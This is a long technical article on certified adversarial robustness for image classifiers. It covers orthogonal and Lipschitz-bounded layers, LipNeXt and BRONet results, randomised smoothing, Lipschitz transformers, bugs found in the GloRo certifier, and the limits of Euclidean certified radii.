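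### Why orthogonal layers make the bound tight

The simplest way to limit a layer's gain to one is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm. This turns singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so it also reduces the gain in directions that were already within the limit.

The weakening builds up over many layers. Suppose each layer halves the second of two numbers and then swaps them. Two such layers halve any change to the input, and ten shrink it 32-fold. The layer-product bound is still 1, so the certified radius is only 1/32 of the true distance to the boundary.

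The singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal one, so multiplying by it preserves the length of any vector. A stack of orthogonal matrices therefore has a gain of exactly one in every direction, however the matrices line up, and the layer-product bound is exact. An activation that sorts values in pairs or takes absolute values also preserves the length of a small change, whereas a ReLU discards part of it.

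The last layer has to reduce thousands of values to a few scores, so it must ignore most directions. But if its rows are perpendicular and of length one, the gradient of the margin still has its full length of √2 when it reaches the image. The margin then falls as fast as the formula assumes, at least near the image, so the certified radius is only slightly smaller than the true one. As further evidence that preserving the gradient's length matters, Hu and colleagues mention that several kinds of layer that only have to keep their gain at or below one end up nearly orthogonal after training.

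### Building an orthogonal matrix from free numbers

Ordinary training changes each weight separately, which would soon spoil an orthogonal matrix. Many networks therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it by a formula. One formula uses the matrix exponential:

1. Take any square matrix, for example θ with rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.2).
2. Subtract its transpose. This gives A = θ − θᵀ, with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). Such a matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign.
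3. Compute exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …
4. The result has rows (0.878, −0.479) and (0.479, 0.878), a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

This works for any θ because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also the inverse of exp(A). A matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal.

A computer can add up only finitely many terms of the series. Stopping after A²/2 in the example gives a matrix with rows (0.875, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.875), which lengthens every signal by 0.8%. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC, 2021) also uses a shortened series. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, warn that SOC layers can therefore have a gain above one, which would invalidate the certificate.

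The Cayley transform, another method from 2021, replaces the series with a matrix inverse, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Lai and colleagues use a reflection in their network, BRONet:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a trainable matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses the part of a signal that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V has the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3). The formula needs no series, and the matrix to invert is small. It cannot produce every orthogonal matrix (the rotation above is out of reach), but in experiments networks with many such layers did as well as those with more flexible ones.

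Convolutions need an extra step, because making each filter orthogonal does not make the whole layer orthogonal. At each frequency, a small matrix describes the layer, and BRONet and the Cayley method apply their formulas to each of these matrices separately. Szegedy and colleagues used the same kind of matrices to bound AlexNet's layers. Working this way requires each layer to take the Fourier transform of its input and then transform the result back.

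### Other ways to limit the gain

Some layers keep the gain at or below one without an orthogonal matrix. The almost orthogonal layer (AOL, 2022) divides each column of W by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the matching column of WᵀW. This sum takes little computation, and the division always brings the spectral norm to one or less.

The convex potential layer, also from 2022, is the residual layer that Murari and colleagues analysed, with W divided by its spectral norm and the factor τ set to its maximum of 2. A successor, SLL (2023), replaces the spectral norm with sums like those in the almost orthogonal layer. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these constructions in one software library, so that researchers can swap layers and test which combinations work at ImageNet scale.

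LipNeXt instead changes the training algorithm. An ordinary update adds a matrix to the orthogonal weight matrix, and the sum is rarely orthogonal. Hu and colleagues use the gradient to compute a small skew-symmetric matrix A and multiply the weights by exp(A). Since exp(A) is orthogonal and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, the weight matrix stays orthogonal. In two dimensions, each update adds a small angle to a rotation.

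Because the updates are small, a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop after A²/2 when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. In two dimensions, cutting the series off there lengthens signals by less than one part in five million per update. These errors add up, so Hu and colleagues reset all singular values to exactly one at the end of each pass through the training data. Leaving out this reset lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

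### Rewarding the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can classify every image correctly with margins close to zero, and its certified radii would then be too small to be of much use. The Lipschitz constraint prevents it from enlarging its margins by scaling up its scores, as an ordinary network can, so the training loss has to make it use its limited slope to separate the classes.

For a radius of 36/255, the formula requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. A hinge loss penalises any shortfall from this target, so an image with a margin of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the loss and one with a margin of 0.34 adds nothing. A smoother alternative subtracts 0.20 from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so that class still has the highest score only if its original margin was above 0.20.

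GloRo, a 2021 method, adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L times the target radius. If the extra class has the highest score, the prediction is not certified at that radius. EMMA, the loss that LipNeXt uses, adjusts the added term for each image according to which rival classes are close.

Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. They found that an earlier loss's unlimited reward for margin could dominate training. Their logit annealing loss reduces the reward once an image's margin is large enough, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

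The choice of target also affects accuracy on unaltered images. A loss that rewards wide margins makes the network misclassify more of the images that lie close to a decision boundary. The results at different radii therefore partly reflect what each team trained for.

### Almost fifteen points in seven years, and more with extra data

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports that BCOP, an early orthogonal convolutional network from 2019, reached a certified accuracy of 58.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. The table shows later results that Hu and colleagues collected, all from networks trained without synthetic images. LiResNet, a residual network from some of the same researchers, is trained by estimating the gain of each block and penalising the product of these gains.

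| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC (2021) | 27 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
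| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, but it misclassifies more unaltered images than any other network in the table. The larger LipNeXt does slightly worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on CIFAR-10's small training set of 50,000 images.

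Synthetic images from a diffusion model ease the data shortage. With them, BRONet reaches 87.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 78.3% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% and 81.7%. Its lead over BRONet in certified accuracy shrinks as the radius grows, to 1.3 percentage points at 108/255 (55.8% against 54.5%). Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains require increasingly large amounts of new data.

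The formula for the orthogonal matrix seems to matter less than the table suggests. Lai and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting the gain in networks of similar size, all trained with synthetic images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley method came within 0.6 points of BRONet's reflections, whereas the two are 9.2 points apart in the table. Most of that larger gap probably comes from the rest of the architecture, the loss and the training procedure.

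These figures are not comparable with the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network achieves under attack on RobustBench. In that test, every colour value can change by up to 8/255, so the whole change can have a length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 36/255.

### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt has no convolutions and no attention. It represents an image as a grid of positions, each with the same number of channels, and passes the grid through a series of identical blocks. Each block does the following:

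1. It adds a learned number to each position, which tells the network where in the image that position is.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The remaining three quarters stay in place.
4. It multiplies the channels by Rᵀ, which undoes R, and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias.
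5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Every step preserves the length of a small change. Only the shift combines information from neighbouring positions. Without it, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

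Hu and colleagues chose shifts because of a theorem about filters that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a filter preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The reason is easiest to see in a single row of pixels. Two rows with one bright pixel each, in different places, are perpendicular, and a filter that preserves distances must keep them perpendicular. Filtering them produces two shifted copies of the filter. If the filter had several non-zero entries, some pair of copies would overlap at a single pixel, where both are non-zero, so they would not be perpendicular.

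This argument needs a row almost twice as long as the filter. On a row of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length, an exception that the paper's statement of the theorem omits. The theorem holds for small filters on images of ordinary size.

The partial absolute value in step 5 can sort a pair of values if the pair is rotated before and after. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives the difference and the sum, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back puts the larger value first. For (1, 3), the rotated pair is (−2, 4)/√2, the absolute value makes it (2, 4)/√2, and the reverse rotation gives (3, 1). A network with orthogonal matrices can learn these rotations, so the partial absolute value and sorting in pairs can represent the same functions when half the channels take the absolute value.

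Researchers can, however, vary the share of channels to adjust how nonlinear the layer is. Three quarters worked best, but only by a small margin, with a certified accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 72.9% for half the channels, 72.5% for all of them and 72.7% for sorting in pairs.

After the last block, LipNeXt reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This operation has a gain of one, whereas averaging over n positions would have a gain of only 1/√n and would waste much of the permitted slope.

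### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two standard radii. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
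| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The 8-point lead at radius 1 is over a network about 40 times smaller. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet trained with synthetic images, despite having 23 times as many parameters. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 4.7 points higher. Even so, an ordinary 50-layer residual network classifies about 76% of ImageNet correctly, so the guarantee still lowers accuracy by almost 20 points.

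A change of length 1 can turn one colour value from black to full brightness. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a typical ImageNet input, it changes each by about two thirds of a brightness step. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet were about 2.5 long, which is more than even the larger radius.

The case for LipNeXt depends more on how it scales. Hu and colleagues trained smaller versions on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the width, which quadruples the number of parameters, added 3 to 4 percentage points. Extra depth helped up to 64 layers, which reached 26.9% at a width of 2,048, but 128 layers did no better. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

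Despite having a billion parameters, the largest LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes for each pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. BRONet's frequency calculations use complex numbers, for which current software offers no fast low-precision format. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, and trains with 16-bit numbers.

LipNeXt is the most recent of the Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers that Brau and colleagues describe in their tutorial of October 2026.

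### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading methods for guarantees measured in Euclidean length. Smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, the certified radius is

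(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz guarantee in another form. Averaging over the noise limits the gain of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is.

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so smoothing estimates them from thousands or tens of thousands of passes per image. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of smoothing have therefore tested at most 1,000 images. Estimating the shares also leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong. A Lipschitz network needs one pass, and its certificate is certain if the program that computes it is correct. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster version of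 smoothing, with tests on devices as small as a Raspberry Pi 4.

### Transformers

A transformer's Lipschitz constant is harder to bound because of attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' values. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

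An example with three one-number tokens, 0, 10 and −10, shows the cause. The first token's product with every token is zero, so all three weights are equal and its output is zero. Changing it to 0.001 gives 10 slightly more weight and raises the output to about 0.067, a gain of about 67. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to about 6.7, a gain of roughly 6,700. The gain grows with the square of the tokens' spread, and that spread has no limit.

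Limiting the inputs to a fixed range makes the constant finite, but its value then depends on that range. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the products with squared distances between tokens. This gives a finite bound for inputs of any size if the layer uses the same matrix for both tokens in each comparison, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. *LipsFormer* (2023) points out that sharing the matrix lowers accuracy, and uses the cosine of the angle between tokens instead.

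Certified accuracy for image transformers has been low. Menon and colleagues list 33.1% at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 for CertViT, an attention-based model. Their own model, LipShiFT, reaches 65.2%, but it replaces attention with shifts, much as LipNeXt does. They also multiply LipShiFT's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate (the share of signals that training switches off at random), which is valid only if the finished network shrinks its signals by the same factor.

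In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout the training of language models. They also removed layer normalisation, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average and divided the attention products by a larger number than usual. They measure a change by the largest root-mean-square change to any token, so their bounds do not translate into the image radii above.

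A small model with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. The larger model, with 145 million parameters, learned from internet text:

| Language model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Spectral norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Spectral norms capped at 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Spectral norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

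The caps in the table apply to a rescaled spectral norm that matches this measure of change. The capped model also needed four times as much training text to match the ordinary one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees nothing in practice and is probably a poor guide to the model's real gain. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the capped model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The caps also helped with training, since the same architecture without normalisation or caps failed to train.

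Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) proved in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that transformers built from steps like those of the 1-Lipschitz residual layers can approximate any function in a suitable class with a limited Lipschitz constant, regardless of the number of tokens. The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

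## Certified networks that still fail: program errors, lost distinctions and other kinds of change

A certified radius comes from a theorem about exact numbers, but a program computes it with rounded ones. If that program has a bug, it can certify images that an attacker can still alter to change the network's answer. Even a correct certificate can be unhelpful. The radius may include images that belong to another class, for which the network should change its answer. It may also leave out changes that hardly matter to people, such as moving a picture by one pixel.

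### Errors in a certifying program

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for GloRo, the 2021 method that adds an extra class for answers it cannot certify. They found two bugs and a rounding problem, each of which could make the program certify answers that a tiny change to the input would reverse.

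One bug affects networks with small weights. For every layer except the last, the program estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. To rescale the vector to length one after each step, the program divides it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which avoids division by zero.

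This small addition matters when the vector becomes tiny. If a layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one step multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰. The program then divides by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, so the vector has length 0.09 instead of one, and it keeps shrinking. For a small network containing this layer, the program calculated that the margin could change by at most 1.89 × 10⁻⁵ per unit of distance, but the true figure is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

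Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker could make this error much larger. They took an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45% and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. The two changes cancel in the product of the layers' gains, but the program increasingly underestimated the gain of the layer whose weights were shrinking. At a radius of 1.58, the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42%. Yet they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682. An attacker could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with this program would believe it was robust.

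The other bug concerns ties. The program should have compared the highest score with the score of every other class, but it left out all classes whose score equalled the highest. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing to compare and certified the answer at any radius. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so its certified radius should be zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

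The rounding problem appears with weights near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest that a standard 32-bit number can hold at full precision. The square of such a weight is about 10⁻⁷⁶, which the computer rounds to zero. For a test network with two such weights, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every answer at every radius.

Ordinary weights and images are unlikely to trigger these errors, but an attacker who supplies the network or the image can trigger them deliberately.

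### Estimating from below and from above

Even without bugs, power iteration is a poor basis for a guarantee. It measures a matrix's gain in one direction, and the spectral norm is the largest gain in any direction, so the estimate can never exceed the true value. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1% too low, the radius is about 11% too large.

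Gram iteration, which Tobler and colleagues use instead, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The Frobenius norm is therefore never smaller than the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. Replacing the matrix M with MᵀM squares every singular value, so the largest one makes up more of the sum. After n replacements, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the original matrix's spectral norm.

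The table compares the two methods for a matrix with singular values 3 and 2. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components along the two singular directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | True value | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3 | 3.0003 |

Gram iteration gives a valid bound after any number of steps, but each step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

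Rounding could still push the result below the true value, so Tobler and colleagues calculate with exact fractions. These would soon become too long to handle, so the program cuts off each number after 16 decimal places and adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound. It also computes square roots from above, by repeatedly averaging a guess r with x/r. For the square root of 2, the guesses 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422 are all above the true value.

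The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification for every input. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

This extra care lowers certified accuracy very little. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own program. The true share can't be much higher, because attacks succeeded on about 2.5% of the images. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but this is done only once per network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

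The proof assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, but a real network rounds at every layer. The program is also limited to fully connected ReLU networks without biases, so it can't certify the networks with the best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Networks with orthogonal matrices don't need power iteration, but their guarantee holds only if the matrices stay orthogonal after rounding. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers in training, so its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. The 16-bit format that Hu and colleagues use has a precision of about 0.4%. If rounding raised the gain of each of 32 layers from 1 to 1.004, the Lipschitz constant could reach 1.14, and the certified radii would be 14% too large. Resetting the singular values to one after each pass through the training data limits such errors. Computing an upper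 bound on the gain of each finished matrix and using it in the certificate would account for the error left in the weights, but not for rounding while the network runs.

Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's program good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for networks in safety-critical or security-critical use.

### When the answer should change

A classifier that gives every image the same answer has an unlimited certified radius, because no perturbation can change its answer. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this extreme case to show that a network can respond too little as well as too much. In a linear classifier, the largest singular value determines how strongly the scores can react. Input changes along directions with small singular values have little effect on the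 scores, and those that the matrix maps to zero have none. Limiting the largest singular value does not prevent the others from being zero.

They illustrate this with points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point lies on using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and it is almost always right on test points. Yet changing only the other ten coordinates, by a vector of length about 0.7, moves a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output.

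Ordinary image classifiers also ignore many differences between images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained an ImageNet network that can run backwards, from its outputs to an image. Its error rate of 29.5% was close to that of standard networks at the time. The network has as many outputs as inputs, but uses only 1,000 of them as class scores. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining outputs for a second photograph and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. For an ordinary 152-layer residual network, a gradient search produced images that looked like one photograph but had nearly the same class scores as another.

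The researchers attribute this to the usual training loss, which does not train a network to use further evidence once it can predict the label. To demonstrate this, they added to each MNIST training image a pixel whose position indicated the digit. A residual network made no errors on these images but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits without the pixel. When the background texture indicated the digit in training but was random in testing, the error was 87.8%.

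The proposed remedy trains a second classifier on the outputs that the main one does not use, and penalises the network if the second classifier can still identify the digit. In the reversible network, this lowered the error from 57.1% to 34.7% without the extra pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. Reversibility alone is therefore not enough, because the final step can still discard information that identifies the digit.

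These changes to the images were often large, and none of the networks had certificates. To test whether a small change can also alter the true class, the 2019 paper limited how much an MNIST image could change. For each digit, the researchers searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing for slight rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then altered the digit to look more like that image, and 40 people judged the results. Most people saw a different digit in 55% of the altered images when the attack changed about 26 pixels on average, and in 21% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3.

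The evidence that robust training makes this problem worse is mixed. On images whose class had changed after a few pixels were altered, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to resist such alterations and 58% for another robust network. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on none of the images, and no network agreed on more than 5%.

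*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a trade-off between two weaknesses: changing the prediction when the true class stays the same, and keeping the prediction when the true class changes. A certificate guards only against the first weakness and can make the second worse.

A certified radius is too large if it reaches an image of a different true class. If the network classifies the original image correctly, the certificate then guarantees that it misclassifies the other one. On MNIST, a limit of 0.5 per pixel must lead to this kind of conflict. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changes of at most 0.5 per pixel can turn any image the same uniform grey, which puts that grey image within the limits of every digit. Conflicts already occurred in the experiment with a limit of 0.3.

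The right radius also depends on what changes in the image. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. Removing the ball is a change of Euclidean length 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph has length 24.3. A radius large enough to cover the nearly invisible change also covers the removal of the ball.

Certified Euclidean radii are currently much too small for this to be a common problem on photographs. The largest standard radius for ImageNet is 1, less than a twentieth of the change that removes the ball. Images that are already ambiguous are an exception, since even a tiny change could reasonably alter their class. If larger radii become possible, researchers will have to choose them based partly on the distances between classes. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other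 than others, so a single radius may not suit every class.

### Changes outside the radius

The standard ImageNet radii are very small when spread over a whole picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, as in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced LiResNet. If each value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change is √150,528, or about 388, times that amount. The table gives changes in brightness levels, of which an ordinary digital image has 256. It assumes that values run from 0 to 1, as the 255 in the radius 36/255 suggests.

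| Typical change per value, in levels | Euclidean length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.14 | Standard radius of 36/255 |
| 0.29 | 0.44 | Rounding to whole levels |
| 0.66 | 1.0 | Larger standard radius |
| 1 | 1.5 | One level everywhere |
| 1.8 | 2.7 | Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on GoogLeNet |
| 8 | 12.2 | Usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 |
| 16 | 24.3 | The nearly invisible change to the tennis ball picture |

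The smaller radius doesn't even cover the rounding that happens when someone resizes a photograph and saves it as an ordinary image file. Networks usually tolerate much larger random changes, so this rounding is unlikely to change the answer. But an attacker who changes every value by a single level, which nobody would notice, already exceeds both standard radii.

Shifting a picture slightly often changes the input much more still. If a picture that is black on the left and white on the right moves sideways by one pixel, one column of 224 pixels switches between black and white in all three colour channels. This change has length √672, or about 26, which is 26 times the larger radius and about 180 times the smaller one. A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of about 37 to guarantee the same answer after this shift.

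Rotation has a similar effect. Turning a picture by one degree moves the middle of each side by about two pixels, so sharp edges there no longer line up with the originals, though people would hardly notice. In their MNIST attack, Jacobsen and colleagues assumed that even rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels leave a digit's class unchanged, and they checked this with human judges.

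A certified network may still handle such movements well if its training images include them, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (Kamath, 2020) reports a trade-off between giving the same answer after rotations and resisting adversarial perturbations, so improving one can reduce the other.

Supporters of certification can reply that a limited guarantee is still valuable. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against better ones. A valid certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. Certification also works with other measures of change. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose certificate counts how many edits to the text leave the answer unchanged. For images, a useful measure would have to treat a small shift as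 a small change and the removal of an object as a large one, which Euclidean length does not.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, it will make the same mistake on every similar image the certificate covers. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class when the network is in use, and no current method comes close to that.

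The results from Tobler and colleagues show how often this happens. The table compares the share of test images that are certified with the share that are both certified and classified correctly.

| Dataset and radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Certificates for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

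On CIFAR-10, more than one in five certified answers were wrong. Certified answers were still correct more often than the others, about 78% of the time compared with about 40%, because the network tends to have larger margins when it is right. This pattern comes from the test data and could be weaker or absent for other kinds of images.

Certified robust accuracy leaves out these wrong answers, but calculating it requires the correct labels. Someone who uses the network on a new image sees only the answer and its radius.

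*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* notes that some ImageNet pictures have wrong labels, and that many show several objects but have only one label. A network that has to keep a wide margin around a single answer may then be learning the wrong task. The paper suggests certifying that the right class stays among the network's top few answers, or certifying a label for each part of the picture.
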